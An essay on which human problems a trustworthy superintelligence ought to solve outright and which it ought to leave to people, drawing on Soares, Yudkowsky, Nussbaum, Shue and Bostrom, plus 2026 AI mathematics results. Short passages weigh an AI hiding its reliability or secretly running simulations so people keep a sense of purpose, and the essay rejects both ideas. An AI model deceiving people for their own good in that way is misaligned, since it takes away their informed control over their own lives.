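# Which problems a restrained superintelligence should still solve outright

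## What it means for a superintelligence to hold back

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Most writing about such systems is about how people could build one without losing control of it. In a smaller body of work, much of it by researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), writers assume that somebody has managed this and that the superintelligence has good aims. They ask whether it should do all the good it can, such as curing diseases, settling scientific questions and ending shortages.

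Their doubt rests on the familiar premise that some problems are worth having. Climbers choose not to take the cable car, and parents who finish their daughter's homework every evening do her no favour. When part of the good lies in a person's own effort or choice, a helper that removed the difficulty would remove that good too. If it removed every difficulty, it could spoil the lives it set out to improve. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, quotes Bill Gates on a peaceful world that has dealt with hunger and disease: "What purpose would humans have then?" Science fiction raised the same worry much earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, cites *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots keep people alive and free of pain but have no regard for their liberty. He counts that future as lost, even though the machines work as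 designed.

Restraint here is a superintelligence's policy of leaving people to work on some problems that it could solve itself, for the sake of those who have the problems. A system that leaves a disease uncured because it can't cure it is not showing restraint, nor is one that withholds a cure because its owner wants a better price.

### What Soares would leave and what he would end

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. When people bring up global warming or politics, he tends to remark that such problems would be easier to fix with superintelligent friends. In *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* (2023), he reports that people often reply that a life without problems would be terrible, since overcoming obstacles is part of the fun.

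He fully agrees that an AI could destroy all the value in the future by solving everyone's problems so aggressively that no joy or meaning remained. He guesses that in a good future, people still make real decisions with real consequences, can still make a mess of things, and still face obstacles from the universe.

A good future "probably" also puts an end to a great deal of senseless death, and to bad things happening to good people for no reason. A brief lapse of judgement would no longer have disproportionate, horrific and irreversible consequences, as when a driver looks at a phone for two seconds and kills a child.

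Soares wants people to be able to fail, but without some of the consequences they now face. Someone could still lose a business through a bad decision. For some problems, then, the superintelligence would rule out the worst possible result but leave people the choice and the chance of getting it wrong. Soares offers no argument for drawing the line exactly there, and he hedges nearly every item with "my guess" or "probably". He also distrusts lists of goods in general. He says today's philosophers have not got the good exactly right, and an AI that followed their best list to the letter would fail. He would rather build a superintelligence that comes to care about the things people care about, including the ones nobody can yet describe.

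Soares insists that superintelligent friends are a long-term goal, and that nobody should aim for them with a first attempt at superintelligence. He thinks the first job is a "minimal pivotal act", a single limited achievement that ends the period of acute danger from AI and gives people time to work out how to make such friends. The debate over this kind of restraint therefore concerns what to want from a superintelligence that people have good reason to trust. A mistrusted one should be tightly controlled, but for quite different reasons.

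### What people would want if they knew more

Soares lists giving people everything they ask for as one way to ruin the future, so a superintelligence cannot simply grant every request. The best-known alternative is extrapolated volition, which is what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the person they wish to be. Yudkowsky introduced the idea with an example about a man named Fred choosing between two boxes.

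Fred wants a diamond, which is in either box A or box B. He guesses A and asks a friend for that box, but the friend knows the diamond is in B. Giving him box A would grant his request but let him down, because he wants the diamond. If he had known where it was, he would have asked for B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B.

The friend can know Fred's volition and still not know how to act on it. In Yudkowsky's example, the friend could advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, or just hand him B. The friend could also destroy box A with a flamethrower, secretly move the diamond from B to A, or let Fred take the empty box so that he chooses more carefully next time. These options differ greatly in how much they leave to Fred. If Fred cares how he gets the diamond as well as whether he gets it, that preference is part of his volition,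 which may then call for restraint.

Yudkowsky gives a harder case than missing facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind might find that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided on it.

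Yudkowsky grades extrapolations like this by their distance from the living person. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once somebody explained. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. At long distance, today's Fred would find his own supposed wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks human helpers should stay at short distance, because people are bad at guessing each other's deeper wishes and too fond of interfering for somebody's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to a wish-granting machine. He thinks a genie that warned Fred his wish was dangerous, and then granted it because Fred insisted, would differ little from a murderer with a gun. So in 2004 he already wanted help that allows some mistakes but refuses to carry out fatal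 ones.

A superintelligence would affect everybody at once, and people want different things. Yudkowsky proposes that it follow coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the part on which people's extrapolated wishes agree. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example that nearly everyone, however much they learned, would want not to be killed by an AI trying to turn the world into paperclips. They might never agree on the best pizza topping, though. An AI following CEV would prevent the paperclip disaster and not interfere with people's choice of toppings.

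Yudkowsky weighs agreement by how strongly and clearly people hold a wish, so a weak, confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. He also asks for less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In his example, there is an 80% chance that people's far-future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That is a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. In the same paper, he moved these rules from the AI's starting design to a set of features that a good world might turn out to have. The asymmetry still suits restraint, because it makes an AI quicker to prevent disasters than to arrange people's lives.

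CEV can give an AI two different reasons to hold back. The AI leaves pizza alone because people disagree about it, and that reason would disappear if they came to agree. But people might also agree, on reflection, that they want to do some things themselves, such as bringing up their own children with help available but nobody taking over. The AI would then hold back because people agree, and further agreement would strengthen its reason.

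In another post, under his username So8res, Soares says builders should aim for "something like 'CEV'" in the long term but shouldn't try it first. According to Arbital, CEV might suit a project's second AI, after a first one with a narrow task has removed the immediate danger.

### Solving a problem outright

Fred's boxes and the pizza don't show where helping with a problem becomes taking it away. *Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) approaches this question by asking how help from a much stronger mind affects the person who receives it. Yudkowsky saw two dangers. The help can be strong enough to break the link between people's choices and what happens to them. People can also trust the help so firmly that they stop using their own strength, like some heirs with hundred-million-dollar trust funds. A clever enough AI might avoid the second danger by hiding how dependable it was, but Yudkowsky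 rejects this because he wants to actually steer his own life, not just believe that he does.

The link between choice and outcome can break. For example, a powerful AI aims for a person to have at least $1,000,000 and forecasts that they will make $999,750 if left alone. It gives them $250 and lets them earn the rest as forecast. Measured in dollars, the AI has hardly interfered, since the person made 99.975% of the money.

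But if the person had done nothing, the AI would have forecast that and handed over the whole $1,000,000, so the person's work made no difference to the total. If the AI instead gave a flat $1,000,000 and left, whatever it expected the person to earn, the person's earnings would add to the total.

| The person earns | Total if the AI fills the gap to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives a flat $1,000,000 |
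|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The flat gift is four thousand times the size of the $250, but Yudkowsky suggests that it constrains the person less. With the flat gift, each dollar the person earns adds a dollar to their total. Under the gap-filling policy, their earnings don't change their total until they exceed $1 million.

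Solving a problem outright means removing it for everyone it affects, whatever effort they make. Advising people, assisting them or topping up what they achieve leaves the result dependent on what they do. Although the $250 is a small top-up, the policy behind it solves outright the problem of reaching a million, which is what the person was working towards. The flat gift also solves a problem outright, since nobody who receives it can end up with less than a million, but it leaves open how much further the person can get. An AI can therefore solve one problem permanently and leave a related one untouched, and the size of its gift is a poor guide to which problem it has solved.

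Yudkowsky imagines an opponent objecting that if physics is deterministic, the person's future was fixed anyway. He replies that the person's decisions are part of the physics that fixes it, whereas an AI that surveys the options and picks the outcome beforehand takes the decision away. The opponent then points out that the AI gave the person $250 and left, so someone who stopped working at that moment would have only $250. Yudkowsky answers with Newcomb's Problem, in which a very good predictor has put a fortune in a closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone and leave a smaller, visible prize. People who take only the closed box treat their choice and the prediction of it as linked. By the same reasoning, if the person had decided to be idle, the AI would have predicted this and given them $1,000,000.

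Someone who rejects that reasoning will treat the $250 as fixed and find the gap-filling AI nearly harmless. They will disagree less if the AI stays and makes up each year's shortfall after the year ends, because effort below the target would then plainly earn nothing, whatever one thinks of Newcomb's Problem.

The objection Yudkowsky takes most seriously is one he raises against himself. Suppose an AI gives someone the same flat $1,000,000, but only because it has calculated that this will bring the person to exactly $1,999,750, the total it was aiming at. On his view the constraint is back, although the gift and the person's work are the same as before. So he seems to be judging a life by the private reasoning of the machine that helped. It is hard to see how any AI could help someone whose preferences depend on details like that, or why Yudkowsky, who takes only the closed box in Newcomb's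 problem because it works, would care here about anything except results.

His answer is that people sometimes care only about the result and sometimes also about how it comes about. If he were trying to cure cancer, he would not mind whether he or the AI found the cure. But people may care about making their own way in life, and an AI that means to help has to respect such preferences, even awkward ones. He adds that the reasoning shows in the outcome, since an AI with no target in mind would be unlikely to choose $250.

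A reader's comment under *Free to Optimize* puts the point more simply, suggesting that what matters is what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less hard. This weakens the objection considerably. The AI aiming at exactly $1,999,750 would have given a lazier person more, while the AI with the flat gift would not. People could distinguish the two by their policies without assessing their motives, but they would still need some way to learn what those policies are.

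Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence could avoid both dangers by improving the world's rules and otherwise leaving people to get on with their lives. The rules would be stable and simple enough to understand, so people could treat them as they treat gravity, which they study and build around because they know it makes no exceptions for their aeroplanes. In 2004 he had similarly hoped that humanity's shared volition would pick a small set of background rules instead of managing each life in detail. His example of a rule to replace was that people age, weaken and die. A commenter on the later essay doubted that the improved rules could stay simple, because the improvements people want are complicated, and rules that captured them might need a mind to run them.

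Even if the rules stay simple, somebody or something has to choose them, and each choice determines which problems people will still have. For example, the rules could solve involuntary aging outright but leave investors to deal with the losses from their bad investments. Soares gives examples of both kinds of problem but no principle for classifying new cases, and writers since have proposed several tests for doing so.

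## Five tests for deciding which problems to solve

Soares does not mention dementia or failing marriages, and his examples alone do not show whether a superintelligence should solve such problems. Five tests can help decide. One comes from a reader's comment on his essay, and another from a phrase in his own writing. The other three draw on philosophers writing about what governments owe their citizens, or about treatments that would improve healthy people. Governments face a similar choice, since they also have to decide what to guarantee to everyone and what to leave to people's own efforts.

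### Do people want the solution or the work?

People want some problems gone, but they take up others, such as crosswords, because they enjoy the work. A reader commenting under *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* drew this distinction, and hoped that every important problem of the first kind would be solved as soon as possible while people kept the second. This gives the purpose test, under which a superintelligence should solve a problem outright if the people who have it want only the solution, and leave it to them if doing the work is part of what they want.

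Cancer is the best example for this test. The commenter grants that the fight against cancer can inspire people and guesses that most medical researchers are motivated by their own part in it. But the commenter also thinks "no sane person" would refuse to press a button that eliminated the disease forever. Yudkowsky likewise would not care whether he or an AI found the cure, although in *Free to Optimize* he does care who earns his million dollars. The same person can want only the solution to one problem but want to do the work on another, so the test has to be applied to each problem separately.

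The purpose test also has to start from the people who have the problem. An oncologist may love her work, but her patients want to be rid of their disease, and a rule that protected what she enjoys would leave cancer uncured. Sometimes, though, the same person wants both the result and the work. A woman nursing her dying father wants him to be comfortable, and she also wants to be the one who looks after him. A superintelligence could probably make him more comfortable than she can, but the purpose test doesn't settle whether it should take over.

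The commenter also suggests that the pleasure of working on a problem may depend on how much the solution matters, so that a theoretical question is far more absorbing when the whole of civilisation is at stake than when it is a trivial puzzle. If so, a superintelligence that solved everything important would leave people with problems that no longer felt worth the trouble. The commenter tentatively proposes an immersive simulation of the search for a cancer cure, or large-scale puzzles on which nobody's life or happiness depends. But if people inside the simulation know that no patient is waiting, they again have nothing at stake, and if they don't know, the superintelligence is deceiving them in a way that Yudkowsky rejects. Another reader would have the AI think like a game developer, predicting how hard each person wants a goal to be and adjusting the world to match. People's efforts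 would still make a difference, but the AI would decide how hard it was to succeed.

Cancer is still worth curing, just as house fires are worth preventing even if firefighters then have less to do. But solving a problem can leave people who never had it worse off.

### Did the person choose the problem, and can they leave it?

In *Creating Capabilities*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2011) compares a person who is fasting with a person who is starving, an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Both go without food, but the one who is fasting could eat. In Sen and Nussbaum's terms, the two have the same "functioning" (what they actually do or are) but different "capabilities" (what they are able to do or be).

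Sen and Nussbaum's distinction between starving and fasting suggests the consent test. A superintelligence should leave a problem to a person who took it on freely and can drop it, and consider solving it if they never chose it or cannot get out. Hunger is the best example. Making sure everyone eats, by force if necessary, would end fasting as well as starvation, while making food available to everyone would end starvation and still let people fast. Nussbaum wants governments to give people this kind of choice. She and Sen disagree with Richard Arneson, another philosopher who uses the capabilities approach, when he argues that governments should use their power to make people take up healthy habits.

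Consent is not always enough to justify leaving someone alone. Nussbaum notes that virtually everyone who shares her approach would prohibit slavery even where a person had agreed to it by voluntary contract. She also says a government should never give people the option of humiliation. In her example, a government gives every citizen a penny, treats those who pay it back with respect, and humiliates those who choose to keep it.

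A lack of consent also doesn't always show that a problem should be removed. Children don't choose to learn to read, and many would stop if they could. Nussbaum defends compulsory education because, without what it gives them, adults would not have choices at all.

A situation can also pass one half of the test and fail the other. Someone who joins a religion at birth did not choose it but may be able to leave, while someone who becomes a slave by contract chose slavery but can't leave it. Since the slave is clearly worse off, being able to leave seems to matter more than having agreed to enter. A superintelligence could therefore solve the limited problem of making sure people can leave a situation, without deciding for them whether they should.

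### How bad is the harm, and can anything undo it?

Soares hoped for an end to "disproportionate, horrific, and irreversible consequences", and his three adjectives suggest a harm test. A superintelligence should solve a problem outright if the harm is severe and nothing can make up for it later, and the case is stronger if the harm is out of proportion to anything the sufferer did. The clearest example is a child killed by a driver looking at a phone, because the child did nothing wrong and permanently loses everything.

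Reversing a loss is different from compensating for it. Nussbaum argues that the most important human capabilities differ in kind, so a nation cannot make up for a lack of one with more of another, or with money. Someone who loses her savings can get the same amount back, but no payment can return ten years spent in prison. A superintelligence would make more harms reversible. If it could completely repair a severed spine, it would have less reason to stop people from climbing.

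Fault matters less than the wording suggests. Few people would refuse a free cure to a drunk driver who paralysed himself by hitting a tree, even though the accident was his own fault. Fault matters more for moderate losses, such as a business failing because of a bad decision, since an owner who could never lose anything by deciding badly would have little reason to decide well.

Climbing without ropes is a counterexample to the harm test. A small slip can kill, so the harm is severe, irreversible and far out of proportion to the mistake. The test therefore implies that a superintelligence should make every fall survivable, but some climbers would object that the danger is part of why they climb. Nussbaum counts risky sports among the matters on which people can reasonably disagree. She finds ordinary safety rules plausible unless debate shows that a ban, such as one on boxing without gloves,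 would restrict freedom so gravely that people could not live with dignity. She expects few bans to be that serious and would leave most of them to ordinary politics.

### Does everything else depend on it?

In *Basic Rights*, the political philosopher Henry Shue argued that the rights to security and subsistence come before others because nobody can enjoy any right without them. Nickel, in *Poverty and rights*, quotes Shue's account of subsistence: unpolluted air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care. A writer on the Oxford University Press blog extends the argument to severe but preventable disease, remarking that there are "no functioning political rights for the prematurely dead." The chapter *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)* considers the possibility that rights are worth nothing to people who have no protection against attack.

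Under the need test, a superintelligence should solve a problem outright if people who have it cannot securely pursue anything else. Famine is the clearest example. It stops religious people from worshipping and ambitious people from working, so a superintelligence can end it without first settling what people ought to live for.

An obvious objection is that hungry people do write poems and cast votes. *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?* (Yonehara, 2021) reports that some of Shue's critics deny that any right is basic in his sense, and that the philosopher Thomas Pogge offers a counterexample. But for Shue, a right justifies a demand that society guarantee something against the standard threats to it. A hungry man may vote today, but he cannot count on his vote if a landlord can silence him tomorrow by withholding food. Basic needs call for solving outright for the same reason,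 since food is not guaranteed if people can lose it through bad luck or too little effort.

Woodward (2002), in *Shue on Basic Rights*, offers a different counterexample, which concerns how rights are guaranteed. He contends that Shue's argument entails a duty to establish a world government with coercive power, and that such a government would undermine other rights that follow from the same argument. Nobody could then guarantee all of these rights at once. A superintelligence powerful enough to secure everyone's basic needs would raise the same problem. It might need worldwide police powers to end violence, and people living under those powers could reasonably feel less secure in their liberty.

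Nussbaum draws the line differently, holding that a decent political order must bring every citizen up to an "ample" threshold in ten capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, which means planning one's own life; affiliation with other people; living with concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material surroundings. Each individual has a separate claim to each capability, so a comfortable family does not excuse the neglect of a daughter. She leaves matters that are not central to dignity to ordinary politics. Her theory therefore has the structure a restrained superintelligence needs, with a guaranteed minimum and a large area above it that people settle for themselves.

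Her list is much longer than Shue's, and she argues for its less obvious items. She includes play partly because many women do a day's paid work and then all the housework, a burden that also interferes with their friendships, political participation and health, and partly because she thinks play is itself part of a worthwhile life. She does not protect trivial abilities, such as whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head.

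Sometimes the minimums compete. Poor parents in the Indian state of Gujarat may feel they must keep a child out of school because the family needs the child's wages to survive. A government with little money faces a real dilemma, but a superintelligence that ended the family's poverty would remove it. Nussbaum's thresholds still don't yield an exact rule. According to *Nussbaum's political liberalism*, a critical paper, she wants each nation to set its own level and believes that every nation now falls short. A reviewer for Public Discourse complains that she never specifies the levels.

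### Would anyone bring the problem back?

Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast Clearer Thinking, told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that people agree much more on what they don't want than on what they do. Nearly everyone wants less illness and poverty, but people disagree about whether those in a good society should still work hard or spend their days in intense pleasure. Under the return test, which relies on this agreement, a superintelligence should solve a problem outright if people who were rid of it would not, on reflection, bring it back. Smallpox is the best example, since health workers eradicated it decades ago and nobody campaigns for its return.

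The idea is related to the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised in *The Reversal Test* as a check on status quo bias, the mistake of judging an option better because it is how things already are. In one experiment they cite, Californian electricity customers were offered six combinations of price and reliability. Some customers already had much more reliable service than others. Of these, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with poor service, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

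Bostrom and Ord's test works on anything that varies by degree. Suppose somebody thinks it would be bad to raise people's intelligence, even by a safe method. We can ask them whether it would be good to lower it. If they say that would be bad too, they must think the present level is a local optimum, with better consequences than any level slightly above or below it. On a typical curve of how good the consequences are at each level, few points are local optima. It would be a coincidence if the present level were one, so the objector owes a reason for thinking that it is.

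The test applies to the fear, which Lederman quotes from Gates, that people would have no purpose if a superintelligence ended hunger and disease. Anyone who shares this fear should consider whether slightly more hunger and disease would make the world better by giving people more purpose. If not, they need to explain why the present amount is right. Nobody chose the number of malaria cases to help people flourish, so it would be surprising if it were the best number. Crossword solvers, by contrast, pick the puzzles that suit them, which is a reason to expect the difficulty to be about right.

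Bostrom and Ord allow several other ways of meeting the challenge. Evolution may have set a value well, as it probably did with the size of the heart relative to the body. The burden of changing may outweigh the benefit, which could be why the United States should not adopt the metric system. The risk of a very bad result may outweigh a gain that is likely but small. Some people hold that ethics concerns only people who exist or will exist anyway, and not the better-off people who might replace them.

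To deal with such replies, Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the double reversal test. They imagine that a poison gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage that nobody can prevent. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and surely people should take it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone cleverer than people are today. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had taken the therapy without ever being poisoned, so there is a strong case for taking it in that situation too. The judgement that nobody should add poison already takes into account any costs and risks of having cleverer people.

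The argument also applies to disease. If a new strain doubled malaria cases and a vaccine brought them back down, nobody would withdraw the vaccine when the strain died out just to bring cases back up to the old number.

The reversal test has several limits that bear on restraint. Bostrom and Ord say it is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wider range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum. Solving a problem outright is usually a large change, since it reduces the amount of the problem to zero. The test also doesn't fit an unproved theorem, because somebody either has proved it or hasn't. It doesn't always favour change either. Making everyone four inches taller, for example, would bring no clear benefit and would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles. Most importantly, Bostrom and Ord deal only with consequences, and they mainly set aside the view that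 the value of a situation depends partly on how it came about. People who want a superintelligence to hold back often hold that view, so they may care who found a cure even if they agree that the world is better with it.

Because of these limits, the return test uses a simpler swap of before and after. A Forum entry, also titled *The reversal test*, describes this as a related method. Someone unsure about moving to a new city imagines already living there and asks whether they would move back. The choice doesn't have to be a matter of degree, and they can take into account how they came to live there.

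The return test has a serious counterexample in Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would simulate whatever experiences people liked. Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene separately suspected that most people would refuse to connect to it, but would also refuse to disconnect if they were already connected. The Forum entry reports that experiments by Felipe De Brigard and Dan Weijers have largely confirmed this. The customers with unreliable electricity were content in much the same way. A superintelligence could therefore connect all of humanity, find that few people wanted to leave, and claim to have passed the test. To guard against this, the test should require both that people with the problem would get rid of it and that people without it would not take it back. Eradicating malaria passes, but the experience machine fails because most people outside it would refuse to connect.

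*Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* (Caviola, Mannino and colleagues, 2014) adds loss aversion, risk aversion and omission bias to the list of errors that can distort such judgements. The article is theoretical, so it identifies likely errors without measuring them. All of these could affect people's answers about a superintelligence, and so could excessive enthusiasm for new things. Bostrom and Ord expect their opponents to accuse people of that last bias.

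### Ten problems under the five tests

The verdicts below come from this reference's own application of the tests, not from the writers discussed above. "Solve" means that a test gives a superintelligence reason to solve the problem outright, and "leave" means that it gives reason to leave the problem to the people who have it. "Split" means that the answer depends on the person or the facts of the case.

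| Problem | Purpose | Consent | Harm | Need | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | Solve | Solve | Solve | Solve | Solve |
| Chronic pain | Solve | Solve | Solve | Split | Solve |
| Dementia | Solve | Solve | Solve | Solve | Solve |
| Grief | Leave | Solve | Split | Leave | Leave |
| Loneliness | Split | Solve | Split | Split | Solve |
| A failing marriage | Leave | Leave | Leave | Leave | Split |
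| A forced marriage | Solve | Solve | Solve | Solve | Solve |
| Civil war | Solve | Split | Solve | Solve | Split |
| An unproved theorem | Leave | Leave | Leave | Leave | Split |
| A novelist's block | Leave | Leave | Leave | Leave | Solve |

All five tests give the same verdict on malaria, dementia and forced marriage. This is weaker evidence than five independent judgements would be, because a harm that cuts people off from everything else is usually also severe and unwelcome. The phrase "on reflection" matters for forced marriage, because a woman whose family married her off at fifteen may say at forty that she would not change it. Nussbaum refuses to judge what people are owed by their existing preferences, since circumstances can distort those preferences.

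The need test gives mixed results for chronic pain because the pain varies in severity. Some people hold down a job and raise children with a bad back, while others can think of nothing but the pain. Shue's argument clearly applies only to the second group. Nussbaum's threshold covers more people, because her list includes the ability to avoid pain that does no good. Relying on Shue alone would leave untreated a great deal of pain that nobody wants or would take back once it was gone.

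The tests disagree most about grief. Nobody consents to losing a husband, and a widow can't choose to stop grieving, so the consent test favours solving. Yet many mourners would refuse a drug that ended their grief, because they would feel that something had gone wrong if a death left them unmoved. Nussbaum counts the ability to grieve among the capabilities that a society should protect. Consent is a poor guide here because grief comes with loving someone, which people do choose and would choose again. The harm test gives a mixed result because for most people the worst of the grief passes, while a few never recover. A superintelligence could help those few and leave ordinary mourning alone. It could also prevent the death itself, but that is a separate problem with different answers.

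The purpose test gives a divided verdict on loneliness, because most lonely people want friends who like them for themselves, so their own part in making a friend is hard to separate from the result. The consent test is clear, since solitude that someone has chosen isn't loneliness. Loneliness can do grave or slight harm, and a new friend can usually end it. The need test again depends on whose list one uses. Affiliation is one of Nussbaum's ten capabilities, but lonely people can vote, work and worship, so company is not basic in Shue's sense. Hardly anyone would ask to be lonely again. The verdicts favour ending loneliness, but a superintelligence can't end it the way it could end malaria, because a friend has to be someone who could have chosen not to be one. It could remove poverty, distance or illness that keeps people apart.

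A couple whose marriage is failing usually chose each other and can separate, and they want the marriage to recover through their own affection and effort. The result of the return test depends on how the marriage is repaired. A couple who received good advice would hardly want their quarrels back. If they found out that a superintelligence had adjusted their feelings, some would want the old trouble back so they could know that their feelings were their own. The row describes only two adults. If they have children, the harm and consent tests give less reason to leave things alone, because the children did not choose the marriage and cannot leave it.

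A civil war gives a mixed result on the consent test, because some of the fighters volunteered but the civilians under bombardment did not. The result of the return test is also mixed. People who won their freedom through a war might go through it again if there were no other way to get it, but none of them would if they could have the freedom without the war. So the war contains two problems, the killing and the political dispute behind it. Every reason in the table for ending the war concerns the killing. A superintelligence could stop the killing and leave the dispute to the country's people.

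Mathematicians choose their theorems, can give them up, and aren't greatly harmed by failing. The return test is hard to apply here because nobody can make a proof unknown again. If asked beforehand, many mathematicians working on a theorem would prefer to keep working on it themselves, while an engineer who needed the result would be glad to get it from anyone. If a cure for a disease depended on the theorem, we would also have to apply the tests to the disease, and the results would outweigh the mathematicians' wish to prove the theorem first.

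The tests disagree most clearly about the novelist's block. Four favour leaving it, but no writer who got over a block would ask for it back. The tests conflict because "solving" the block can mean two things. A superintelligence that wrote the missing chapters would take over the work the novelist wanted to do. If it instead cured the insomnia or anxiety behind the block, she could then write the chapters herself.

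## Intellectual, creative, personal and social problems

People usually propose leaving intellectual, creative, personal and social problems to humans, and a novelist's block is a creative one. But each kind includes problems that hardly anyone would want to keep, such as medical research (intellectual), severe depression (personal) and famine (social). The kind of problem therefore doesn't settle whether a superintelligence should solve it, but it helps to show what people would lose if it did. For example, a mathematician loses something different when an AI proves her theorem than when it chooses her husband.

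### Intellectual problems

One thing people could lose is achievement. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford treats an achievement as a process together with its product, such as a search and the proof it leads to. The process must be difficult, meaning that it takes intense effort, and the person must competently cause the product, meaning that they understand well enough how their activity brings it about. A lottery winner meets neither condition. The alchemist who found phosphorus by boiling down urine in search of gold worked very hard, but he had no idea that his process would yield it. Bradford doesn't require the product to be valuable. A mountain climb produces nothing useful, but she thinks it is worth something because it exercises the climber's will and reason.

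Her conditions give a fairly precise answer when an AI already has the solution. If an AI has proved a theorem and a mathematician who hasn't seen the proof works one out herself, her work is as hard as it would have been before the AI proved it. She also understands how each step leads to the result, so the proof is her achievement, though the discovery isn't, because anyone could already have got the theorem by asking the AI. If she sends the AI a one-line request instead, she causes the proof about as competently as a patron causes a painting. The AI removes the chance of first discovery, which only one person or group could ever have had.

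Mathematicians reached this position in 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates the change from May, when an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an open question in geometry. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. On 6 October it released 722 papers at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts 13 famous open problems that people claimed to have solved with AI that year. From 2015 to 2025, people claimed to have solved about three a year, none of them with AI.

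The claims vary in strength. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. OpenAI's October papers are less secure. The company has already retracted some because of mistakes, according to Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*.

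The people involved also contributed very different amounts. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, repeats a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert work with Claude and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. By Bradford's standard, whoever typed the prompt has almost no claim to an achievement. Alpöge clearly met the difficulty condition. The case that he competently caused the whole proof is weaker, since he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

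### What mathematicians lost and gained

In *Care for a little more AI?*, Duminil-Copin (August 2026) described what one unsolved problem had given him. He won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2022. He works on percolation, the study of networks whose links are open or closed at random, like the pores in a rock. If each link is open with probability *p*, then θ(*p*) is the probability that a given point belongs to an infinite connected cluster. This probability is zero below a critical value, *p*c, and positive above it. The most famous conjecture in the field is that θ(*p*c) = 0, meaning that no infinite cluster exists at the critical value.

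Duminil-Copin tried to prove a conjecture early in his career and failed. But he met his main co-author in percolation because both were working on a simplified version of it. He also tried the same question for a model of magnetism, which led him to Michael Aizenman, and together they revived a method from the 1980s that was later used to solve many other problems. He counts his years with the conjecture as a success. He also thinks it would be absurd to deny that problems with direct and urgent applications will benefit from AI.

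Five weeks later OpenAI released its papers. According to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), the papers solved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public, and he cried so hard that he woke his daughter. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, remarked that one cannot unhear a spoiler. Matt Zaremsky's group had spent four years approaching a proof of the Boone–Higman conjecture in algebra. He compared the group to archaeologists slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton until a company dynamited the site, handed over the bones and drove off. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, grieved for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her percolation problem more than for the answer.

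Bradford's account covers only part of this loss. Zaremsky could in principle ignore the published proof and finish his own. Duminil-Copin, though, never had a proof of θ(*p*c) = 0 to be proud of. He valued the problem as a shared question that brought people together and led them to other results, which it could do only while it was unsolved. He can't get this back by refusing to read the solution, because his colleagues will have read it.

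András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, doesn't think such losses justify keeping AI away from chosen problems. He argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that if solving the problems does nothing for the wider public, people will wonder why anyone should pursue them, and if it does benefit the public, keeping AI out withholds that benefit. He imagines cancer researchers turning down a cure that AI could find in weeks because they value the process of running experiments.

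The comparison is less damaging to mathematics than Juhász suggests. A cure works on patients who know nothing about it, but much of a theorem's value depends on somebody understanding why it is true. Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) contains a declaration in which he and 24 other Fields medallists call problem-solving a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. On their view, a problem can be important even though a bare answer to it is worth little. Juhász anticipates this objection and replies that a readable proof gives people new techniques to study and extend. Roman Sauer describes a case of this in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), where he reports that a favourite trick of his turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart".

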